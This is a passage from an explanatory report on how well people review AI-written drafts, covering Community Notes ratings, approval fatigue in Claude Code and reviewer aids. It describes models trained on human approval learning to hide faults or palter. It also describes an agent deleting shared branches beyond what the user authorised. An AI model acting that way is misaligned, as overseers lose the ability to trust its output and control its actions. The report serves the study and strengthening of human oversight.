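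The students were also less confident in their judgement of outputs in which they saw minor flaws than of outputs they rated perfect, by 0.43 points on a five-point scale. Students will rate a flawed output perfect if they can't see its flaws, so non-experts may be most confident about the drafts that need an expert's review.

Sellers who accept AI-written product listings on an online marketplace have an advantage over these students because they usually have the product in front of them. Someone selling a second-hand lamp can see that it is plastic and would hesitate to accept a listing where it is described as brass. But the same seller may not know whether the wiring meets the safety standard mentioned in the listing, and so would accept a false claim about it without hesitating.

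For this reason, a high acceptance rate is weak evidence that the listings are accurate. If, as in the T-shirt shop, 10 percent of drafts were faulty and sellers rejected 35 percent of the faulty drafts and 5 percent of the good ones, they would accept 92 percent of all drafts, and about one accepted listing in 14 would be faulty. If they caught no faults at all, they would accept 95.5 percent. A marketplace could truthfully advertise the higher figure as a sign of its sellers' satisfaction, even though its listings had become less accurate. Programmers who approve an AI agent's commands one after another also choose only between yes and no, with the added problem that approving can become a habit.

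### Approval by many people

An organisation can ask many people, rather than one, to accept or reject a draft. The largest example with public data is Community Notes, a programme on the social media platform X in which volunteers write corrections to misleading posts and rate one another's notes. AI systems have also been able to propose notes since September 2025, but people's ratings still decide which notes are published. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who run both the programme and one of its AI writers, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that this writer alone produced 52 percent of the notes that raters approved in June 2026.

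A note doesn't need a simple majority. It needs support from people who usually disagree. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the core of the method, which models each rating as

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is raters' general tendency to call notes helpful, and i_u is the individual rater's generosity. The product f_u × f_n measures how well the note's slant matches the rater's viewpoint. The remaining term, i_n, is the support that slant can't explain, and X uses it as the note's helpfulness score.

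Suppose that μ and i_u add up to 0.4 for every rater, and that raters belong to two camps with viewpoints of −1 and +1. One camp gives note A an average rating of 1.0 and the other gives it 0.2. These ratings fit a helpfulness score of 0.2 and a slant of −0.4. Both camps give note B a rating of 0.8, which fits a score of 0.4 and no slant. If nine of the ten people who rate note A come from the camp that likes it, its average rating is 0.92, higher than note B's 0.8, but note B's helpfulness score is still twice note A's. The real algorithm also pulls the scores of notes with few ratings toward zero.

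This kind of agreement filters out approval that comes only from partisanship, and it brings in people who may know something the writer didn't. *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), an article in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, describes AI notes that treated Donald Trump as a former president during his second term. Raters blocked them. Some evidence also suggests that approved notes tend to be accurate. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Allen and others that found 97 percent of the notes it examined on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate. But that study predates AI writers, and there are plenty of authoritative sources on vaccines.

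*AI Writers on Community Notes*, an analysis by the think tank R Street of data from September 2025 to March 2026, found that raters approved 18.0 percent of AI notes and 8.9 percent of human ones. Among notes that received enough ratings for a verdict, raters approved 88.8 percent of AI notes and 68.5 percent of human ones. R Street treats the second comparison as a measure of quality, but AI and human writers chose different posts, and neither comparison measures whether the notes were true.

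Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with human notes on the same posts. Raters approved 13.1 percent of the AI notes and 18.0 percent of the human notes, but the human notes had usually appeared first and collected more ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had a slightly higher average score, 0.21 compared with 0.18. When one person rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post, the two ratings were the same 71 percent of the time.

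Raters can also tick reasons for their verdicts, which suggest where the advantage came from. Among ratings that were less than fully favourable, raters marked AI notes as argumentative or biased less often than human notes (15.4 percent compared with 22.3 percent) and complained less about missing or unreliable sources. They marked the two kinds as incorrect about equally often (24.0 percent for AI notes and 22.6 percent for human notes). AI notes drew fewer unfavourable ratings, so raters may still have found errors in them less often overall, but the ticked reasons provide no evidence that accuracy contributed as much to the advantage as tone and sourcing did.

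The AI notes did worse on whether a correction was needed at all. Raters gave "not needed" as a reason in 25.7 percent of the less favourable ratings of human notes and 36.6 percent of those of AI notes, often because the AI writer had taken a joke or an opinion literally. R Street also found this to be the most common complaint about AI notes. Like the software engineering students, the raters often objected that an output didn't suit its purpose, which a person can judge without looking anything up.

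Agreement among raters doesn't rule out an error that none of them has the evidence to recognise. People with opposite politics, for example, may be equally unable to tell when a video was filmed. The way responses are used also matters. Suppose the T-shirt shop shows its new logo to 500 customers, and one customer in 100 would recognise that it resembles another company's mark. There is a 99 percent chance that at least one of the 500 will notice. Hundreds of approvals will outweigh those few objections if the shop only counts votes, but the crowd becomes a useful safeguard if the shop asks for comments and investigates even one credible objection.

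Counting public votes may also overstate how many independent judgements were made. *UI-Bench* cites a 2013 experiment in which a single early up-vote raised a post's final score by about 25 percent. On X, another risk is that a few contributors write many of the notes. The news site Indicator found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 percent of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. If one of them repeatedly makes an error that raters also tend to miss, that error can appear in thousands of notes.

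Rejection doesn't always stop a wrong draft from spreading either. In October 2025 an AI writer proposed a note claiming that MSNBC's video of a protest in Boston was from 2017, though the video was new. X never approved the note, but raters could see it while it was waiting, screenshots spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post he later deleted.

X has also tried letting raters do more than vote. Since February 2026, an AI system has drafted "collaborative notes" and revised them in response to people's suggestions. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) found in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* that raters considered the final versions more helpful than the first drafts. However, only 1.8 percent of collaborative notes won approval, compared with 14.1 percent of notes written by AI alone. This gap doesn't show that suggestions make notes worse, since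 collaborative notes also received fewer ratings (a median of five, compared with 12). About three-quarters of the posts they addressed had attracted no other note, perhaps because those posts were harder to correct.

X treats each revision as a new note, so approval doesn't carry over to text the raters never saw. This protects readers from changes made after approval, like those that could alter the kettle copy. But people have to rate the note again, and only 41 percent of those who rated a first version returned to rate the second.

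### When acceptance becomes the training target

Developers can use people's decisions about drafts to train the next version of a model. A rejection gives the model little to learn from because it doesn't show what was wrong. If the shop owner rejects a bracket, he may dislike its curve, size or colour. Picking one design out of four is somewhat more informative, since it conveys up to two bits of information instead of one, but it still doesn't give a reason. An edit, such as the kettle editor's change from 1.7 litres to 1.5, shows where the fault was and what the person wanted instead.

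In *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback* (2025), designers ranked AI-made interfaces, commented on them, marked problem areas on the image or edited the design file themselves. The researchers turned this feedback into pairs of a better and a worse version, then trained a scoring model to give the better one a higher score. The two versions in a ranked pair may differ in dozens of ways, whereas those in an edited pair differ mainly where the designer made changes.

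A model can still learn the wrong lesson from edits. If a physician rewords a message but leaves a wrong dose in place, the edited example has better phrasing and the same dangerous error. Neither an edit nor a rejection can convey a property that the reviewer never noticed. The feedback also depends on which outputs people see. In the interface study, designers gave feedback on only the best eight of every 32 outputs, and the researchers acknowledge that their data therefore lacked many poor designs that a scoring model needs to learn from.

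Training a model on acceptance can also lower the catch rate, because the model can get more drafts accepted by making its faults harder to notice instead of making fewer of them.

| 1,000 drafts, 5% false rejections | Faulty drafts | Catch rate | Accepted | Faulty share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 35% | 92.0% | 7.1% |
| Training halves the faults | 5% | 35% | 93.5% | 3.5% |
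| Training makes faults harder to see | 10% | 17.5% | 93.8% | 8.8% |

The model that hides its faults gets a slightly higher acceptance rate than the model that makes half as many, so a developer who looked only at that rate would prefer the model that hides them. Training for acceptance therefore rewards both hiding faults and making fewer. The calculation doesn't show which change training would produce first, since that depends on which is easier to learn.

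Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually works by training a reward model to predict which outputs people prefer, then adjusting the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores higher. The researchers gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers to reading questions and its computer programs were correct, then compared these judgements with the known right answers. After RLHF, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. In the results that *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reproduces, human-judged performance rose by 9.4 points, while actual performance fell by 1.8.

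Later work has weakened this evidence considerably. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original study's code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result, because they made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. For the programming task, the reward came from an automatic check of whether each program passed the two easiest tests for its problem, not from human approval. When Chandna and colleagues corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim.

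They repeated only one experiment, so the others are in doubt but not refuted. They also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The 2024 study is best read as an early attempt to measure that incentive, and its figures shouldn't serve as estimates of how much current models mislead their reviewers.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF and found that the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating rose to more than 80 percent. On a benchmark called Marketplace, the trained model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements). These are the faults people are most likely to accept when they judge a product description by how it reads.

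Community Notes now uses a system of this kind daily. Miller and colleagues' AI writer uses past ratings to decide which posts deserve a note, to train the model that writes it and to filter out drafts that people would probably reject. After publication, it withdraws notes whose early ratings predict failure. The writer also searches the web for evidence, and a separate filter compares some notes with screenshots of their sources. But the evaluation measures approvals, views, speed and the number of ratings used, with no independent check of accuracy.

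Three members of the same team had co-written the 2025 proposal by Li and colleagues, which warned of "helpfulness hacking", in which a model learns to write persuasive but inaccurate notes. X could test for this by having fact-checkers who can't see the ratings check a random sample of approved notes against outside sources before and after each round of training. If approval rose while the share of accurate notes stayed the same or fell, the training would have made the notes more persuasive but not more reliable.

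## Whether reviewers look: trust, habit and workload

Reviewers miss many faults that they have the knowledge and evidence to find. In Biro's simulation, most physicians missed a child's ketoacidosis even though the signs were in the message in front of them. Researchers have described three causes, which often occur together but have different origins.

Automation bias leads people to make two kinds of error, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper about AI systems that look for security flaws in code. People make errors of commission when they follow a machine's wrong advice, and errors of omission when they overlook a problem that the machine didn't flag. An editor makes an error of commission if she has the fan heater's product sheet open but leaves in an incorrect "five-year warranty" because the AI system wrote it. She makes an error of omission if she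 overlooks a missing safety warning because she assumes the system would have included any important ones.

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps happening. After approving 60 harmless requests, a person may click "yes" on the next one before reading it. Habituation doesn't require trust, so it can affect someone who distrusts the software.

People catch a smaller share of faults when faults are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. It happens even when people search without a machine's advice.

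An experimenter could separate the causes by changing one condition at a time. If reviewers caught more faults in the same drafts after being told that a trainee wrote them, automation bias would be the likely explanation. Moving a dangerous request from sixtieth place to first would test for habituation, and putting the same faulty drafts in a batch with many other faulty ones would test for the rarity effect. In ordinary work, all three conditions change together, because reviewers trust a good AI system, approve its output many times in a row and seldom see it fail. A reviewer may also check less on purpose, as in Lijo's model, because checking a reliable system is rarely worth the time.

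### When faults are rare

In the original study of the low prevalence effect, *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), observers looked for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that they missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent did.

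*The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) describes two changes that could explain the increase. When targets are rare, observers usually report a smaller share of them correctly and raise fewer false alarms, which suggests they want stronger evidence before answering "present". They also give up sooner on images without a target. Haste may explain some misses too, since observers in another experiment caught their mistakes when they could correct their last answer.

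Fewer errors escape in total when faults are rare, even though reviewers miss a larger share of them. By Wolfe's figures, observers would miss 35 of the 500 targets in 1,000 images at the higher rate and 3 of the 10 targets at the lower one. The danger is that an organisation will test reviewers on a batch with many faults and assume that they will do as well in daily work. It would then expect them to miss fewer than one of those ten targets, when they would actually miss three.

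Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a report for health-care managers, describes a study in which Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe inserted the same breast cancers into regular clinical work and into a test set where cancer was common. Experts missed 30 percent of the cancers in clinical work and 12 percent in the test set. Because the cancers were the same, harder cases can't explain the difference, although clinical work may differ from a test session in other ways. Detection can fall much further when targets are very rare. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92 percent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time.

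The low-prevalence effect does not appear in every study, though *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes it as stubborn. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses when targets were rare, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

No published experiment appears to have tested the rarity effect on people who review AI-written content. The effect might carry over to an editor who skims for anything odd, since she too has to decide when to stop looking. It should matter less for someone checking a fixed list, such as the twelve facts about the kettle. Rarity also doesn't easily explain the results of Biro's simulation, because 4 of the 18 drafts were faulty.

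In the nearest test, Lijo had an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, check figures that another AI had extracted from company accounts. Each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each escaped error as 600 minutes. Checking a whole draft took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile when more than 27/600, or 4.5 percent, of the drafts were faulty. When the reviewer knew the true error rate, it checked more as that rate rose, though not in the way Lijo's formula predicts. It caught 32 percent of the planted errors with one lookup, 48 percent with three and all of them with nine. The experiment varied what the reviewer knew about the error rate and provides no direct evidence about people.

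### Approving 97 requests in 100

Much of the evidence on habituation to AI approval prompts comes from Claude Code, a programming agent sold by the AI company Anthropic that can run commands on the user's computer. In manual mode it asks permission before running a command or changing a file, so the user does an accept-or-reject review many times an hour. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

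According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), users approve 97 percent of single permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval.

Information theory gives an upper limit on what such decisions can convey. If a person says yes with probability p, one decision carries at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. For a decision that is yes 97 percent of the time, the limit is 0.19 bits. For one that is yes 61 percent of the time, as with plans, it is about 0.96 bits. One decision about a plan could therefore convey about five times as much as one decision about a command.

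The formula doesn't measure how much of that capacity people use. A user who tossed a coin for every prompt would reach the maximum of one bit while conveying nothing about safety. If 3 percent of requests deserved refusal, a user who judged every request correctly would approve 97 percent. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so the high approval rate alone is weak evidence that users approve without checking.

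Users' settings are better evidence that many don't want to be asked. In June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting shell commands run without a prompt. Nearly all of these rules were very broad. Five percent of users allowed any shell command, and another 43 percent allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as permissive. Sixty-two percent had at some point used a mode that skips the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts switched off. These users may have judged the risk acceptable rather than slipped into a habit. Either way, a company can't assume that a person saw each command just because it has a permission system.

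### One dangerous command

Anthropic also tested whether people stop a clearly dangerous request. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a dangerous command, which never ran.

The testers stopped the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 percent. Anthropic's automatic check, given the same commands, blocked 937, or 89 percent. The testers caught about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the automatic check's rate stayed flat.

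The decline fits habituation, but tiredness or a wish to finish could also cause it. Anthropic doesn't report whether it assigned the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, people who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, which would put more careless testers in the late group.

Habituation during the session also can't be the main cause of the misses, because testers let through about 83 percent of the dangerous commands even early on. They may have brought the habit from other software. They may also have trusted the agent, or not expected a danger that appeared only once in the session. The study doesn't separate these explanations.

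Anthropic sells the automated alternative and published the figures to justify making it the default, so an independent replication would be useful. The testers were also working in a test environment rather than on their own projects. Developers whose own files are at stake have more reason to read a deletion command, so the 13.6 percent is not an estimate of their catch rate. But people who know they are being evaluated might take more care than usual.

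In Anthropic's comparison, the testers would also have added little as a second check. The automatic check blocked 937 commands and missed 116. The testers stopped 6 of the 116 it missed (5 percent), so letting either the testers or the automatic check block a command would have raised the total from 937 to 943. By contrast, the testers stopped 137 of the 937 that the automatic check blocked (15 percent). Dangers that were harder for the machine to recognise seem to have been harder for people too, though six cases are too few for a precise comparison.

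Evidence from real use is consistent with this but harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3 percent of the manually approved ones contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in automatic mode. An AI model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Because the sample includes only flagged sessions, the percentages don't apply to ordinary ones.

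### When the draft contains the judgement

How critically people use AI help may depend on the kind of help. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, asked 71 students to find failures in an AI shopping assistant for 12 minutes with AI help and 12 minutes without. One tool suggested messages that might provoke a failure. A second read the conversation and named the type and severity of any failure, and a third drafted the report.

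The 71 students treated the first tool's suggestions as optional: 21 used none, 33 used only suggested messages and 17 mixed these with their own. When the drafting tool was available, they submitted 150 of 160 reports without editing the draft. One student wrote of working with AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

Students also chose the same failure category as the second tool in 264 of the 275 exchanges it flagged (96 percent). Park and colleagues distinguish help that gives people material to reason with from help that does part of the reasoning for them. A student given a suggested message still has to decide what to try and what the answer means, but in a finished report those decisions are already made.

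This looks like automation bias, but the study doesn't establish how many of the unedited reports were wrong, and leaving a good report alone is sensible. Students also had little time and no stake in the shopping assistant. They didn't defer to the tools on everything. The second tool flagged 275 of the 310 exchanges, and students gave a different severity from the tool's in 53 of those 275. They also counted only 51 of their 310 attempts as successful attacks. That count may not measure quite the same thing as the tool's flags, since an attack succeeds only if it provokes the failure it was aimed at, but the gap still suggests that students didn't accept every assessment.

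Other reviewers do check, but in ways that can't expose the fault. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that produced correct work, visible failures or silent defects, meaning faults that cause no obvious breakdown. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. Some ran generic checks that produced no evidence about the defect, and some saw evidence of it but misread it. For example, running a program once to see whether it starts can't reveal that it miscalculates tax for one group of customers. The reviewer would believe that the program worked, and a log would record that she had tested it.

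### More code than reviewers can read

Reviewers' attention also depends on their workload. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague usually reviews before it is merged into the main code.

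By April 2026, developers were producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer had doubled. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Over the same period, the share that AI reviewers covered rose from about 19 to about 84 percent.

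The percentages alone could suggest that people were reviewing less. Applying them to the growth in volume gives a different picture.

| For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person commented | 39 | about 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | about 146 |
| No human review | 11 | about 99 |

People commented on about two-thirds more pull requests, but there were also 50% more reviewers, so each commented on about as many as before. According to He and colleagues, the median reviewer's commented reviews stayed flat at about three a month. Almost all the extra work was approved without comment or received no human review. We would expect this from Naito's inequality when volume grows faster than reviewers' time.

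Reviewers who approve work without comment or leave a draft unedited may still have read it carefully. AI-written pull requests received about 9 percent more human comments than comparable ones by the same author in the same month. They also took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to merging, and were no less likely to receive a human review. Reviewers at this company were therefore not just approving AI work without scrutiny, although the comparison relies on the company's own labels for AI-written code.

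The thinner review caused no visible drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but these measures miss unnoticed faults and code that will be hard to maintain. They also can't show whether the AI reviewers made up for the missing human ones or whether most of the code was already sound. The company had unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects, so other companies may see different results.

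### What reviewers say about the load

Reviewers describe the same pressure. In *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, an article about people who review AI output for organisations, Tate and Yang (2026) argue that employers must value human oversight and budget for it. He et al. quote developers who call the work "an endless stream of AI slop". *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) lists a practitioner's post titled "AI Hasn't Made Developers Faster, It's Made Their Review Queues Longer!" People with a grievance are more likely to write such posts, so the posts show that the complaint exists but not how common it is.

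Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), of Google and the Ad Council Research Institute, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Seventy percent said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 11 percent found its results very trustworthy. Of those who answered a question about checking, about three-quarters said they check its output at least some of the time. The paper also cites an earlier survey in which knowledge workers named lack of time as a barrier to thinking critically about AI output.

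These answers are more consistent with the low catch rates in experiments than one might expect. A person can know that AI systems make mistakes, check some of their output, and still approve the one command they most needed to check. Someone who looks up one answer in twenty could also truthfully say they check "at least some of the time". The survey relied on people's own accounts of what they do, without observing them.

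### Is human review only ceremonial?

Human approval is strictly a formality only if people block dangerous and harmless requests equally often, though Anthropic's figures may make it look like one.

Users in daily work reject about 3 percent of permission prompts. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers rejected harmless prompts, but if they did so at the same rate, their early catch rate of 17 percent would be nearly six times as high. That would mean they could sometimes tell dangerous commands from harmless ones. After 50 prompts, their catch rate of 5 percent would be barely distinguishable from rejecting prompts at random.

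Even at the average catch rate, a user's approval makes a command only slightly less likely to be dangerous. Suppose that one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and that a user stops 13.6 percent of the dangerous ones and 3 percent of the safe ones. About one in 1,120 of the commands she approves is then dangerous. That reduction is too small for her approval to serve as a safety check.

The evidence on other kinds of review is much less discouraging. Transcriptionists removed about nine in ten serious errors from dictated notes, and reviewers at the software company kept commenting on AI-written code. Anthropic still recommends human review of the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to production systems (the live systems that customers use). In its earlier post, Anthropic warns that the automatic check does not replace careful human review of such changes, since the check missed 17 percent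 of 52 real cases in which the agent exceeded what the user had authorised.

Users reject 39 percent of plans, which is the clearest sign that the same people can behave very differently within one tool. A plausible explanation is that a plan describes what the agent intends to do at a level where the user knows what she wants, while a single command may be a line of code whose purpose she would have to work out. Plans may also arrive less often, so users may be less likely to approve them out of habit. Anthropic gives no reason for the difference and reports no experiment that isolates one.

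Users could reject plans more often than individual steps simply because plans contain more steps. If they objected to 3 percent of steps, independently of one another, they would object to at least one step in a 16-step plan about 39 percent of the time (1 − 0.97^16), without examining any step more closely. The agent may also get the goal wrong more often than it proposes a bad command, and users who ask for a plan may be those who already intend to review it.

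Frequent rejection doesn't show that users catch the dangerous part of a plan, either. They may reject it because they prefer a different approach, as the novice programmers in *Beyond Correctness* mostly objected that an output didn't fit the task. A plan can also leave out the detail that matters. In one incident from Anthropic's records, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work on a program, and the agent tried to delete copies on a shared server as well as the user's own. A plan with the same wording would have looked reasonable, and the user would have had to read the command to see which branches it would delete.

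## Aids that make errors easier to catch

Most aids for reviewers help a person recognise a fault or look closely enough to find it, but don't give them any more power to change or stop a draft. For example, a permission prompt that listed every branch the agent was about to delete, and marked the ones on the shared server, would have let the user judge the "clean up old branches" request in seconds. The user knew enough to refuse and lacked only a quick way to see what the command would do.

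### Evidence beside each claim

A tool can show each claim next to the passage that supports it, such as the kettle's capacity beside the matching line of the product sheet. The editor could have opened the sheet herself, so the aid mainly saves time. Suppose a product description takes six minutes to check, four to find the right sheet and lines and two to compare the facts. If the tool finds the lines, the check takes two minutes. The two editors have 14 hours between them, which is enough to check 140 descriptions at six minutes each, or all 400 at two minutes each.

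Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested whether people check more when checking takes less effort. In five experiments, 731 participants had to decide which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route, either highlighted on the maze or written as a list of moves ("left, up, right"). The researchers measured overreliance, the share of wrong suggestions that people accept, which is one minus the catch rate.

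On small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no detectable difference, but on the largest, people who saw it accepted fewer wrong suggestions. At every size, the list of moves was no better than no explanation, presumably because matching each move to the maze is tedious. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it. This would explain why explanations had not helped in earlier experiments, where reading them took about as much effort as doing the task.

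The mazes were a favourable test, though, because whenever the AI was wrong, its route passed through a wall, and anyone who followed the line would see the error. A citation doesn't guarantee that an error will be visible, because the cited passage may not exist or may not support the claim. In Ahuja's tests on real fund filings, about one in 14 cited passages did not appear in the filing when systems summarised a document, and about one in 12 when they compared several. A program can catch these by searching the filing, but a real passage that supports a slightly different claim is much harder to catch. If the heater advertisement promised to warm "any room in nine minutes" and cited the product sheet, the sheet would include the nine-minute figure, but only for a small room. An editor who checked only that the source existed would approve the claim.

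In one small group of 15 people, the software coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong suggestion. This was possible only because the software already had the location of the error. A program can find the kettle error by comparing 1.7 with 1.5, but it usually can't find an error in a paraphrase.

Displaying sources also focuses reviewers on the claims in the draft, so they wouldn't notice that the heater's safety warning is missing. A better display would show the whole product sheet and highlight the lines that the advertisement doesn't use.

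### A judgement before the AI's answer

Some interfaces use what psychologists call cognitive forcing functions, which are interruptions that make people think before they can accept an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, traces them to medicine and aviation, where they include checklists and a "time-out" before a doctor settles on a diagnosis. They are meant to make reviewers look more closely, but they add no knowledge or evidence.

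*To Trust or to Think* (2021) describes an experiment in which 199 people looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI system identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. In the standard designs, people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. The forcing designs made them decide before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it.

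When the AI was wrong, people using the standard designs followed it in 64 percent of cases and found the right ingredient in 8 percent. With the forcing designs, they followed it in 48 percent and found the right ingredient in 27 percent. People without AI help were right on the same questions 49 percent of the time, so the forcing designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost when the AI was wrong. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a short wait.

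The overall score was about the same with the forcing designs (57 percent) as with the standard designs (56 percent), so if people did better when the AI was wrong, they must have done slightly worse when it was right. The averages imply that their score when the AI was right fell from about 72 to about 67 percent. At the same rates, forcing would lower the overall score if only one suggestion in ten were wrong, because the small loss would apply to the other nine. These figures are too rough to show how reliable a system must be before forcing lowers the score, but they are a reason not to add forced judgements to every draft from a fairly reliable system. Participants also found the forcing designs more complex.

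*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* later tested a milder version on text. In its second experiment, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short passages with the help of suggestions. Some received a full explanation of the suggestion, some a partial one that left them to work out the rest, and some none. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on incorrect suggestions, as they did when 264 other people looked for the shortest path through a network. This supports the idea of making people do some of the reasoning, but it doesn't replicate the effect of judging first, because every group was given the suggestion as part of the task.

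A physician who had to write her own reply before seeing the AI's draft would save no time. She could instead make one judgement in advance, such as entering the dose from the patient's record before the system shows the dose in the draft, or naming the most dangerous condition that the message could describe. A hurried physician may type anything to get past this step. And if she enters "stomach bug" for the child with ketoacidosis, the draft will match her answer, and she may be more confident in the mistake than if she had not answered first.

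### A second model that checks the draft

An organisation can have another AI model list suspected errors before a person sees the draft, as VG does with its headlines. The model may detect errors that the person could not, such as a misquoted paper in an unfamiliar field, but how often it does so varies enormously.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 AI reviewers on 357 errors planted in 30 recent research papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from subtle ones, such as an abstract that differs from the text in the second decimal place, to percentages that add up to more than 100. The reviewers also checked each paper without the planted errors, to measure false alarms. The table gives the share of planted errors that each of five reviewers caught in the astrophysics papers.

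| AI reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 46.7% | 80.0% | 73.8% | 82.2% | 70.6% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 18.2% | 79.5% | 75.6% | 72.7% | 61.3% |
| Claude Code, detailed instructions | 26.7% | 91.1% | 71.4% | 55.6% | 61.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence request | 4.4% | 13.3% | 2.4% | 26.7% | 11.9% |
| OpenReviewer-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4.4% | 1.1% |

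On the machine learning papers, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions caught 81.1 percent of the errors, the highest total in the study. OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on reviews from that field, caught 1.7 percent. Saying that an AI checked a text is therefore as uninformative as saying that a person reviewed it, unless the organisation names the system and the kinds of error it can catch. Results also depend on the instructions, as the detailed ones raised Gemini's total on the astrophysics papers from 11.9 to 37.3 percent.

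The citation column shows the difference between giving a model access to evidence and requiring it to use that evidence. Claude Code could download the cited astrophysics papers but never did. Skepthical, which Zubeldia and colleagues built themselves, must retrieve and read them. It caught far more of the citation errors than any other system, though still fewer than half. Its advantage disappeared on the machine learning papers, perhaps because the other models already knew that literature.

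For most of the systems, fewer than 10 percent of the objections to unaltered papers were clearly false. Objections to the mathematics were false much more often, at 30 percent in astrophysics and 67 percent in machine learning among the leading systems. AI models planted the errors and judged whether each review had found them. A person checked those judgements for only one paper, so small differences between systems deserve little weight.

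Adding a second AI reviewer helps less than the individual catch rates suggest. *When Does a Second Model Help* (Song, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 30 computer programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that a Claude model had written, with 150 planted errors. The same Claude model, reviewing in a new session, found 56 of the errors, and GPT-5.4, from a different developer, found 64. Together, the two models found 85 (56.7 percent), while two separate Claude reviews together found 64 (42.7 percent).

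Both reviewers missed the other 65 errors. If their misses had been independent, they would both have missed only about 54 (150 × 94/150 × 86/150). GPT-5.4 found 35 of the 56 errors that Claude had found, or 63 percent, but only 29 of the 94 that Claude had missed, or 31 percent. The models thus tend to miss the same errors. This could be because their training data overlap, or because neither model has the information to recognise some errors. Song cites an analysis of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues (2025), which found that on one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time.

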